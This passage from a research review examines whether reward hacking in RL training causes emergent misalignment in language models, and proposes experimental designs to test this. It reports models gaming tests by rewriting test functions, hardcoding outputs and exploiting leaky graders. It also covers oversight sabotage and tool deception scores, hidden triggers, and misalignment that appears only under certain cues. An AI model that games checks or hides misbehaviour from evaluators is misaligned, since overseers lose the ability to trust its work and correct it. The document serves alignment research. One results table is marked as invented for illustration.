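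Later studies disagree about when this happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the transfer to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the add-on can change each table of weights. They found the strongest transfer at medium ranks and none with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 13% with no system prompt.

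Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the conclusion about LoRA. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. Penalties that limit how far the weights can move also strengthened transfer. So did more data, and with enough sequences even full fine-tuning passed on the trait. Low rank therefore seems to be one of several constraints that strengthen transfer, and an experimenter who uses a small adapter to save money also gets the most transfer.

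The effect is also uneven across models. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard recipe with a system prompt produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Transfer mostly requires a teacher and student with the same base model, although Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different ones. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the network's internal activity, and that training on the teacher's text gives the student a similar pattern. A different base model represents concepts differently, so the same pattern would not represent "owl" there.

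A model can also pick up a tendency to hack this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered the open model Qwen3.6-27B to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. They then trained three copies of the original model on 100,000 number sequences generated by the steered model. These students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried to hack in at most 7.3%, so training on number sequences alone didn't cause the increase.

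This result is strong, but the set-up was favourable because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which carry much more information than the text alone. In another of the team's experiments, a hidden trigger passed to students through 90,000 sequences with probabilities, but it took about 3.4 million with written text alone. An ordinary set of 6,000 transcripts would probably transmit less. But some transfers needed far less data. For example, a student became better at counting letters after training on 11,000 unrelated written answers from a teacher that was good at it.

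*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used agent transcripts, which are closer to the records of a hacking run. It reports that student models picked up a teacher's preference for unsafe actions from safe transcripts, after the researchers had removed telltale keywords. A filter that searches for known hacks is much like a keyword filter, so it could miss the same kind of signal.

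RL can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student learns from its own attempts, which the teacher scores, and never sees any text written by the teacher. It still picks up the teacher's trait through the scores. This could matter when a language model does the grading, but not when unit tests do, because they have no preferences to pass on.

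### Three control sets

The design therefore needs at least three comparison sets besides the hacking transcripts. The first is honest transcripts from the same starting model on the same tasks, for instance from a hack-blocked control run. Training a fresh student on these measures what SFT on this kind of text does by itself, including any confusion it causes. The second is transcripts from the hacking model with every hack removed, which show the effect of its other text. The third is the hacking transcripts rewritten by a model that has never hacked, with the same meaning but different wording.

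The scores below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Training set | Contains hacks | Text from the hacking model | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking transcripts | Yes | Yes | 12% |
| Paraphrased | Yes | Meaning only | 9% |
| Hack-filtered | No | Yes | 6% |
| Honest | No | No | 2% |

In this example, the hacking transcripts make the student 10 points more misaligned than honest ones do. Four of those points appear when the transcripts contain no hacks, so they come from something else in the hacking model's text. The other six depend on the hacks. Paraphrasing the transcripts removes three points, which suggests part of the effect comes from the wording. Each score should be an average over several students, for the same reason that RL experiments need several seeds.

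Wang and colleagues made only the first comparison, between hacking and non-hacking answers. They found that the hacking answers had a worse effect, but their result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the hacks rather than from other differences between the two sets.

Filtering brings a selection problem. A hacking model is most likely to work honestly on problems that it finds easy, so the filtered set will contain easier tasks. The remedy is to use only problems for which the model produced both a hack and an honest attempt. With eight attempts per problem and a hack rate of 80%, about 83% of problems would have both if the attempts were independent:

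$$1 - 0.8^8 - 0.2^8 \approx 0.83$$

In practice, the model will hack nearly always on some problems and rarely on others, so the usable share will be smaller.

The choice of paraphraser matters too. Gisler and colleagues had a GPT-4.1 nano model that liked dolphins paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and used a second model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on the rest preferred dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral paraphraser, and the effect was almost as strong when the sentences insulted dolphins. Only two of the five animals they tried showed a strong effect, but a hacking model clearly shouldn't paraphrase its own transcripts. Even a neutral paraphraser may leave some of the hacking model's traits in the transcripts. The experiment didn't test this, because it started from neutral sentences and measured only whether a biased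 paraphraser adds a trait.

Another way to check for hidden signals is to train a student with a different base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron on the letter-counting teacher's answers, and it reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a control, although it could learn the task well from direct examples. If hacking transcripts made such a student misaligned and filtered ones did not, the hacks themselves would be the likely cause. If only a student with the same base model as the teacher became misaligned, the transcripts would probably be passing on a trait of the model that wrote them.

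## Does misalignment appear only after hacking begins?

Checkpoints saved during an RL run show the order in which the model changed. In a checkpoint comparison, researchers run the same misalignment scenarios on checkpoints from many points in one run and plot the scores beside the rate of hacking. If hacking causes the misalignment, the scores should stay flat until hacking begins and rise afterward.

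A fixed property of the starting model, such as a willingness to deceive, can't be the whole explanation for a curve of that shape. It would be the same at step 0 and step 100, so it couldn't cause a rise in between. But the curve doesn't rule out other things that change around hack onset. The reward jumps, the model stops practising honest solutions, and traits that merely accompany rewarded answers can spread from one checkpoint to the next, as Soubki and colleagues showed.

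### Curves with and without a control

Wang and colleagues tracked both of their o3-mini models through RL. Tool deception and oversight sabotage rose in the model that learned to hack and fell in the control, which had a stricter grader. Both runs started from the same model, so a fixed trait of that model can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. The fall in the control also counts against the idea that these behaviors drift upward during RL regardless of hacking, since it trained on the same kind of coding tasks.

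The order of events is still unclear, however, because the researchers plotted the two scores against training steps and not against the hack rate at each step. If the scores began to diverge well before hacking became frequent, something other than frequent hacking caused the divergence.

Jose and Stastny plotted misalignment and hacking together. Misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to hack, at about the same time as the hacking. In the document-trained models, misalignment stayed flat until the end of training once nearly every attempt was a hack.

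This pattern may be weaker evidence against drift than it looks. Drift should have affected the non-hacking runs and continued after hacking levelled off. But GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt hacks, or when every attempt fails the faulty tests, so misalignment may have stayed flat because the models had stopped learning or had never learned much.

The published curves are also averages over runs, which can hide whether hacking or misalignment came first. Suppose hacking takes off at steps 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 in five runs, and misalignment jumps two steps earlier in each. The average hack rate then climbs gradually from step 6 to step 18, and average misalignment from step 4 to step 16. With ordinary noise in the scores, the two increases would look simultaneous even though misalignment came first in every run. To avoid this, one can plot each run's misalignment against $t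 - \tau_i$ before averaging, where $t$ is the training step and $\tau_i$ is the step at which hacking takes off in run $i$.

### One run in full, the others at a single point

Golechha and colleagues scored every checkpoint of only one run, in which an Olmo-7B model had learned about the hacks from documents. For every other run, they hand-picked one checkpoint from right after hacking peaked.

A single late checkpoint can't show whether misalignment began before or after hacking. Choosing that checkpoint at the peak of hacking also makes the runs harder to compare. A no-hack baseline never reaches such a peak, so the researchers need a different rule for choosing its checkpoint, and the later the step they choose, the more the baseline will have drifted. If misalignment lags behind hacking, or appears briefly and fades, a checkpoint at the hacking peak may miss it or catch it at its worst.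 Choosing the checkpoints in advance, for example by scoring every run at the same five steps, would avoid most of these problems.

The one complete curve has its own selection problem because it comes from one of the institute's most misaligned models. Suppose eight runs all had a true misalignment score of 6%, and chance typically moved each measured score by 3 points. The highest of the eight would average about 10%. A curve that ends at the highest score will usually appear to rise, whatever caused that score. The institute has published checkpoints from its runs, so filling in more of the curves should be easy.

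### Dating the start of hacking

Papers define the onset of hacking differently. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) requires a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a rule for onset that depends less on one arbitrary threshold. The rule finds the first step at which the shortcut is frequent and the gap between the training reward and a cleaner reward is large. The researchers apply it with 12 pairs of thresholds and use the most common result. In their setting, onset differed a lot between kinds of shortcut. Tricks of tone and vocabulary tended to appear early, and self-praise appeared later. A run with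 several exploits may therefore have several onsets.

Whether misalignment appears before or after hacking can depend on the rule used to date the start of hacking. Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a leaky test program, and the hack rate climbed over the last sixty steps of a run of about 200. It passed 25% at about step 164 and was around 40% at step 180. They also tested the checkpoints on unrelated questions that can reveal emergent misalignment, and their figures show misalignment rising near step 169. That is just after hacking began by their own rule, before it began by the 50% rule, and about thirty steps after it began if onset is when the hack rate starts to climb.

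When hacking begins also depends on whether one counts attempts or successes. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the function that tested their code, but didn't prompt them to do so. Both models went through the same three phases in all five seeds. For roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the tests but failed, because the model's solution didn't pass its own tests. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems until about step 25. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that can't fail, and hacking became dominant.

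Hacking begins at step 0 if attempts count, which leaves no earlier checkpoint for comparison, and at about step 25 if only successes count. Wu and Tang call the early rewrites failed hacking, but the model may not have been trying to cheat. A model trying to cheat would be unlikely to write real checks that its own code fails, and language models often add tests to their code out of habit. If misalignment appeared in the first 10 steps of such a run, it would be hard to say whether it came before or after hacking began.

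### What changes before the hack rate does

Beigi and colleagues showed every checkpoint the same set of hacked solutions and asked whether the code solves the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how the exploit works. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The share of hacked solutions on which a checkpoint scored at least 4 on all three questions rose about 40 steps before sustained hacking.

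The models learned to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict what the tests would accept at about step 47, and to explain the exploit at about step 103. The combined signal predicted later hacking better than the current hack rate alone. The table gives the average hack rate 20 steps later for 200 checkpoints, grouped by current hack rate and signal strength.

| Current hack rate | Weak signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
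|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Intermediate | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A checkpoint that rarely hacked but could explain hacks well later hacked more than a checkpoint that already hacked often but explained hacks badly. Removing the internal activity patterns that corresponded to the ability to explain hacks lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, which suggests that this ability contributes to hacking.

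A good code reviewer needs this ability too, so it isn't misalignment. But a checkpoint from before hack onset already differs from the starting model in a way that bears on hacking. The signal also explained 77% of the variation in misalignment between checkpoints, although any two quantities that rise during training will tend to correlate. The order of events would fit if recognizing exploits leads to hacking and hacking leads to misalignment. It fits a common cause equally well, and Beigi and colleagues describe the link to misalignment as a correlation.

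Misalignment may also begin before the tests detect it. Suppose 1% of a model's coding attempts are hacks and 1% of its answers to a misalignment scenario are bad. A training step with 320 attempts has a 96% chance of containing at least one hack, but 100 samples of the scenario have only a 63% chance of containing a bad answer. Because researchers measure hacking on far more text, hacking will tend to show up first even when both start together.

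Measuring a model's internal activity can reveal changes that counting bad answers misses. Wang and colleagues identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that makes the model misaligned when they amplify it. The copy of GPT-4o that they trained on hacks scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but the feature was more active in it than in the baseline. Tracking such a feature through an RL run would give a better date for the start of misalignment.

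### Misalignment before any RL

The clearest case of misalignment without prior hacking comes from synthetic document fine-tuning. In the UK study, fine-tuning on documents about the hacks significantly raised the malign generalisation scores of Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B before RL began, but did not significantly change those of Olmo-7B or GPT-OSS-20B. Golechha and colleagues note that the Anthropic study, by contrast, reported no increase from the documents alone.

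One possible reason is dilution. The institute trained only on documents about reward hacking. According to Jose and Stastny, the Anthropic researchers could leave initial misalignment unchanged only by using a particular set of documents, in a mix where just 1% of the text described reward hacking. But when Jose and Stastny diluted their own documents to 10% and then 1%, initial misalignment rose slightly. Unlike the institute's documents, theirs described hacking as good behaviour, so the documents' content may matter more than their share of the training text.

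If a misaligned disposition produces hacking, the two models that the documents had made more misaligned should have learned to hack more readily. This pattern doesn't appear among the institute's four models.

| Model | Documents raised misalignment before RL | Learned to hack in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B | No | Yes |
| Olmo-32B | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | No |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | No |

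Hacking varied with model family, not with early misalignment. Olmo-7B, which the documents hadn't made significantly more misaligned, also ended up with higher scores than Olmo-32B. This is weak evidence against reverse causation, because there are only four models and the families differ in many ways. For example, when they received the documents, the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full training, while the Olmo models hadn't had any post-training.

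Willingness to hack before RL also did not predict which models would learn to hack during RL. Without hints, the document-trained models hacked very rarely, and the original models never did. When the prompt described the hacks, training on the documents made the GPT-OSS models more likely to hack but generally had no such effect on the Olmo models. Yet only the Olmo models later learned to hack in RL without those descriptions.

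Jose and Stastny's results don't establish reverse causation, in which misalignment leads to hacking. Their documents raised the Monitor Disruption score before RL, and the document-trained models then learned to hack faster, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps. But the documents also taught the models how the hacks work and presented them as acceptable, and either would speed up hacking even without misalignment.

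A small experiment with Qwen3-30B tried to separate knowledge of hacks from approval of them. It used the UK institute's documents and a second version with warnings, at the start and end of each document, that the content was false. Both versions taught the model about the hacks. Before RL, the misalignment score was 2.3% for the original model, 6.2% and 14.2% for two models trained on the plain documents, and 14.7% and 7.3% for two trained on the documents with warnings. The seed made a bigger difference than the warnings, so the baseline for each RL run has to be the score of its own starting checkpoint, not that of another model trained on the same documents.

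During RL, both document-trained groups hacked at similar rates, while the runs without documents didn't hack. The models that hacked mostly hardcoded the expected outputs, which the documents had not described, so the documents may have made them readier to cheat in general, beyond teaching them particular exploits. The runs without documents may also have had less opportunity to hack, because they spent most of their steps learning to keep their reasoning short. Misalignment stayed low overall and had no clear connection to the hack rate, but with two RL runs per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest connection.

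### How to test reverse causation

Runs that start from the same checkpoint have the same misalignment score at step 0, so early misalignment can predict hacking only if the runs diverge before hack onset. A researcher could score every run at a fixed early step and check whether the more misaligned runs begin hacking sooner. This takes many runs, because with four the correlation would have to be at least 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.63 for ten.

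Hack onset is also noisy. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva studied 325 runs of two small Qwen3 models. When they used five runs of a training recipe to estimate its typical onset, the estimate differed from the onset in five other runs by about 24% on average. A higher initial rate of hacking didn't reliably lead to earlier onset, although they cite earlier work in which the initial rate did help predict it. If a model's initial rate of hacking is a poor predictor of when hacking takes over, a general tendency to misbehave probably isn't a much better one. Their dataset records attempts, rewards and detected hacks. A similar dataset that also included misalignment scores could settle the question for small models.

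A second test uses many checkpoints from each run. Let $H_t$ be the hack rate and $M_t$ the misalignment score at step $t$, and fit two equations:

$$H_{t+20} = a + b\,H_t + c\,M_t$$

$$M_{t+20} = a' + b'\,M_t + c'\,H_t$$

If $c$ is positive, then of two checkpoints that hack equally often, the more misaligned one tends to hack more 20 steps later, as expected if misalignment causes hacking. If hacking causes misalignment, $c'$ should be positive. Both could be positive, and a common cause that affects one quantity sooner than the other could make either coefficient positive. Beigi and colleagues' table is a version of the first equation with the ability to explain hacks in place of misalignment.

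Experimenters can get stronger evidence by changing the suspected cause directly. To test reverse causation, they could fine-tune one copy of a model on bad medical advice and another on good advice, then train both on the same exploitable coding tasks. Training on bad advice makes a model broadly misaligned without teaching it about test programs. The experiment would support reverse causation if the misaligned copy learned to hack much sooner across several seeds, and would give it little support if both copies learned at the same speed.

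*Breaking Bad* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a different prior state. Without using any examples of hacking, the researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that represents things going badly, for example after a message that a fix has failed the tests yet again. They tested its role with steering and concluded that it drives reward hacking. So an internal state that precedes and produces hacking need not be malicious, and finding one wouldn't show that a misaligned goal came first.

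Wu and Tang's measurements of internal activity support the same conclusion. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday subjects that differed only in whether they expressed a concept, such as taking an improper shortcut or deceiving someone, and used the average difference in network activity to locate each concept. During RL, the activity for shortcuts closely followed the rise in hacking, while the activity for deception followed it only weakly and less consistently. If a growing disposition to deceive had produced the hacks in these two models, one would expect the activity for deception to follow hacking more closely than the activity for shortcuts. However, models of this size may lack the kind of disposition that people worry about in larger ones.

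Experimenters can also change when hacking begins and see whether misalignment shifts with it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found that the order of the training problems affects when hacking takes over, and that going from easy to hard makes hacking worse. Better orderings of the same problems let a model train for nearly twice as long before hacking became dominant. Wu and Tang made hacking start earlier by limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update. If misalignment rose at the same step regardless of when hacking began, drift would be the likely cause. If it shifted with the start of hacking, drift would be unlikely, though misalignment caused by a trait that accompanies the hacks would shift too.

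### Runs that lose the hack and relearn it

When a model stops hacking and later starts again, a single run contains two onsets of hacking. If misalignment depends on continued hacking, it should fall when the hacking stops and rise when hacking resumes. If learning to hack has a lasting effect on the model, misalignment should stay high during the pause. If misalignment comes from drift during training, it should not track the hack rate.

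In several of the UK institute's longer runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero, and with further training the models learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The researchers saw this most clearly in Olmo-32B and have no explanation for it. They did not examine whether misalignment also fell and returned, and their usual test would be hard to interpret here. A reward near zero suggests that the model had stopped even putting its reasoning in the right format, which earns a small reward on its own. Its output may have been partly gibberish, which the institute's judge marks as aligned. A low misalignment score during the collapse could therefore mean that the model was broken rather than aligned, so the researchers would also have to report how many answers made sense.

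Yudelson and Ivanov caused a milder dip in hacking partway through a run by adding a prompt that forbade it in the strongest terms. Hacking and reward fell briefly, then recovered. Misalignment stayed near zero throughout, so the dip can't show whether misalignment would have changed with hacking. The researchers also talked informally with their models at various checkpoints and noticed nothing misaligned.

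The reward-switch experiment by Beigi and colleagues would be a better setting for this test. At about step 180, when roughly 40% of attempts were hacks, they replaced the leaky grader with a complete one. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the share of honest solutions recovered. After 80 steps, they brought back the leaky grader, and the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Its ability to explain hacks had barely changed while the complete grader was in use. The hack rate and the ability to explain hacks rise together in an ordinary run, but here they separated, so scoring misalignment throughout would show which one it follows. If misalignment fell with the hack rate, the better explanation would be hacking itself or something closely tied to it. If misalignment stayed high, the cause could be either the ability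 to explain hacks or a lasting effect of having hacked.

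## Is it the hacking itself, or what the model takes it to mean?

Experimenters can also leave the hacking in place and change the accompanying instructions. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt permits or requests the bad behaviour, and the researchers remove it before they test the model. If the model hacks as much as before but is less misaligned, hacking alone is not enough to cause the misalignment.

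Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate the method with a harmless example. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model later wrote in capitals but in English. The researchers suggest that the line made the Spanish unsurprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change how it writes in general.

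The same reasoning applies to cheating. Much of the text that models learn from treats cheating as a sign of bad character, so rewarding a model for a forbidden hack may make it more like a bad character in other ways. If the hack is permitted, the model is only following instructions.

### The same hacks with permission

Jose and Stastny tested this in RL. All their runs in the prompted setting began with a system prompt that described two hacks and gave an example of each. In the inoculated runs, they added a few sentences to the end of that prompt. In one version, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script and that the task description was just a guide. In the other, they explained that the run was partly a search for weak spots in the environment, asked the model to hack whenever it could, and called this helpful and aligned.

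The tasks, the exploit and the reward were the same as in the ordinary hacking runs, so they can't explain why the inoculated models stayed about as aligned as models that never hacked. In this environment, hacking seems to cause misalignment only when the model doesn't have permission to hack.

However, a prompt that permits hacking may change more than what the model takes the hack to mean. A model with permission has no reason to hide what it is doing, so its reasoning before each hack is probably more open. If misalignment spreads through the concealment or malicious reasoning that accompanies the hacks, permission would remove that cause without changing how the model regards hacking.

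Permission may also leave the model with less to learn. A rough measure of how far training has to push a behaviour is the change in its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the behaviour. Suppose a model hacks in 1% of its first attempts without permission and in 50% with it, and that both runs end at 99%. The required changes are

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 9.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} \approx 4.6$$

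The inoculated run needs only half as much training pressure to start hacking, so it might have fewer side effects regardless of what the model takes the prompt to mean. To check this, researchers could report the hack rate under each prompt before RL and the total change in the weights during each run.

### Six prompts on Olmo-7B

The UK AI Security Institute got a different result. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-7B six times in the prompted setting, varying the end of the system prompt. In five runs, the ending asked the model to hack, said hacking was okay, told it not to hack, called hacking misaligned, or was neutral. The sixth run had no ending. The model learned to hack in all six runs, soonest when the prompt asked for hacks and latest when the prompt forbade them.

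The highest rates on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague came from runs with inoculation prompts. If permission protected the model, the two runs with permission should have been the least misaligned. The researchers call their results less clear than Anthropic's, and Jose and Stastny describe the study as finding no measurable benefit from inoculation.

The experiment is too small to show that permission does harm. Each prompt had one run, and Olmo-7B's scores vary widely between seeds. The runs also used a KL penalty of 0.02. The researchers later found that they could expect somewhat more misalignment without a penalty, so the prompts may have had little misalignment to prevent.

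Still, a prompt that asks for bad behaviour could have harmful side effects. According to Anthropic's summary of a parallel study by Wichers and colleagues (2025), inoculation sometimes made models comply more with harmful requests. That study used only SFT, but a similar effect could have raised the scores of the permitted Olmo runs.

### Approval that the model learned earlier

Permission might work better if the model already approved of hacking before RL. Jose and Stastny's documents were meant to instil that approval, and the training seemed to succeed. The model described reward hacking more favourably than the original Llama did, even when a second model argued against it over four turns. When the researchers showed it hacks from the RL runs as if they were its own answers, it rated them as better behaved.

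Yet after RL, the document-trained hackers were more misaligned than the ordinary ones. They scored 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, while the ordinary hackers scored 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated approval of hacking therefore poorly predicts what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents could not undo the existing link between hacking and bad conduct because they contained only hundreds of millions of tokens (word fragments), compared with hundreds of billions or more in pretraining. The documents may even have strengthened the link by mentioning hacking so often.

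Another experiment tested whether documents can create a new link between reward hacking and a trait. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results. Llama's answers to ethical questions became more consequentialist when it read the documents and then learned to hack. Neither step alone made its answers much more consequentialist.

This is the study's clearest evidence that what a model associates with hacking affects what else it learns from hacking. The hacks and the reward were the same, and whether the model also learned consequentialism depended only on the documents. This shows that the proposed mechanism can operate, though not that an association with bad character explains emergent misalignment. So far the evidence comes from one model and one environment.

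### A switch instead of a cure

The main objection to inoculation is that it may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. A model that always trains with the same prompt can learn to misbehave only when that prompt is present. It would then pass the tests, which leave the prompt out. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization, meaning that a trait is much stronger when the prompt contains a certain pattern than it is across varied prompts without that pattern.

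Researchers repeated seven published inoculation setups with supervised fine-tuning, some with an extra variant, but replaced the inoculation prompt with irrelevant lines such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In seven of the nine resulting experiments, at least one such line moderately or strongly suppressed some trait, although it gave the model no reason to see its behaviour differently. The effect was absent in one experiment and unclear in another.

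In one setup that used examples of reward hacking, changing only the neutral system prompt between training and testing substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompts also reduced it, but most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompt for each example so that the model could not rely on a fixed phrase. Rewording may also have weakened real inoculation, so the lost benefit is not an exact measure of conditionalization.

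Riché and Warncke also found that some inoculation prompts leave the model almost nothing to learn. When a prompt asks for exactly the behaviour in the data, such as reward hacking, a model that follows it already gives the answers that SFT trains it to give. Its good score afterwards may only reflect this lack of training. They used small models and one seed for each result, and they still think inoculation mainly does what its supporters claim when it works well.

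Other studies found a clearer difference between meaningful and meaningless prompts. When Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, neither an irrelevant prompt nor a placebo worded much like the effective prompt reduced emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a larger comparison on three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation reduced misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the bad trait worked better than placebos.

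Some of the protection remained when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt at test time. If the model had only learned to be misaligned when the prompt was present, restoring it should have brought back all the misalignment. Conditionalization therefore probably explains only part of inoculation's effect, at least in SFT.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a standard test can miss a lot of misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked ordinary questions with and without a system prompt that requested each answer as a Python string. That format resembles the insecure code but is harmless in itself. The table includes two of their other experiments. In one, they trained on harmless chat after the insecure code, and in the other, they used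 data where the user asks for insecure code for teaching.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

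The cue in the last row was a request that resembled the teaching requests in the data. That cue had almost no effect on GPT-4o, so the problem depends on the model. Training on harmless chat afterwards removed most of the hidden misalignment, but mixing it into the training data did not.

This matters for reward hacking because real training runs mix hackable tasks with many ordinary ones. OpenAI's hack-trained GPT-4o scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 ordinary questions, but nobody has reported how it answers the same questions in the format of its coding tasks. A model that looks aligned after learning to hack could be misaligned only when it writes code, which is what developers mostly use such models for.

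Some prompts also trigger misalignment in inoculated models, including prompts that seem harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that even a negated version of the training prompt often elicits the misbehaviour.

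Guessing the right cue is therefore hard. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce internal activity similar to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicts the behaviour's return better than the wording does, so researchers could use it to choose test prompts.

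### Does this happen in RL?

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own answers to get closer to RL than SFT on another model's text does. They asked it for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on 6,000 of them with the request still in the prompt. They trained another copy on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B. When tested with the training prompt, the copy trained on GPT-4.1's answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the copy trained on Qwen's. The copy trained on GPT-4.1's answers showed no misalignment under a similar harmless prompt or one with the opposite meaning.

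Training on the model's own text thus roughly halved the cue's effect. It also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B. Written reasoning helped too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on answers from Qwen, misalignment under the training prompt was 3.1% with Qwen's reasoning and 6.3% without it. The reasoning may act as further inoculation, since it includes an explanation that the user wants a wrong answer.

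These differences may explain why inoculation looked so effective at Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it reduced misalignment there by 75 to 90% in RL, where the models wrote their own attempts and reasoned before writing them. When researchers there instead inserted permission to hack into the records of finished attempts and fine-tuned on them, misalignment remained. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that reward hacking is easier to inoculate against because it is less closely associated with evil than their other training data. They have not tested conditional misalignment in full RL.

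In Jose and Stastny's ordinary hacking runs, training also used a fixed system prompt that the tests left out, and the models still showed misalignment. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a fixed training prompt is enough to hide misalignment when it is absent from the tests. The extra sentences could still have made misalignment depend more strongly on the prompt, and the researchers do not report misalignment scores with those sentences restored.

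A fuller test would train several hacking models with a prompt that permits hacking, and several with a prompt that replaces the permission with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. It would then score each model for misalignment with and without its training prompt.

| Explanation | Permission, prompt removed | Permission, prompt restored | Irrelevant sentence, prompt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
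| Permission prevents misalignment | Low | Low | High |
| Any fixed prompt becomes a switch | Low | High | Low |
| Only the permission becomes a switch | Low | High | High |

The researchers would also need to score the starting model under each prompt. Permission to hack might make the model behave badly even before RL, in which case a high score with the prompt restored would not show what RL had taught it.

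### Persona features

If a hack matters because of what the model associates it with, that association should leave some trace inside the network. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such traces with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice or insecure code, and picked the 1,000 features out of 2.1 million whose activity on the test questions had increased most.

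They then tested these features by steering. If $h$ is the model's activity at one layer and $d$ is the direction that belongs to a feature, steering replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The researchers chose the strength for each feature so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web documents most closely related to the features were often stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models learn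 from ordinary text which kinds of conduct go together.

Training on hacks made the toxic persona feature more active in GPT-4o, but less so than training on bad advice did. The hack-trained model scored 0% on the main test, but the increase may still matter. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, well below the share at which misaligned answers appeared. Hacking could have moved the model in the same direction, but not far enough to produce misaligned answers on the test.

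The researchers also searched for features connected with the three tests on which the hack-trained model did worse. They steered the original GPT-4o with the 100 features that had become most active on those test questions. One feature, active in conversations where a character lies, was the second most effective at raising tool deception. Another, active in descriptions of crimes, was the most effective at raising oversight sabotage. Each raised the scores on all three tests, while the toxic persona raised them for oversight sabotage and invented facts but not for tool deception.

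### What steering can't show

Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but the feature is a mediator only if hacking produced the behaviour through it. Steering doesn't show this, because the behaviour may have had another cause.

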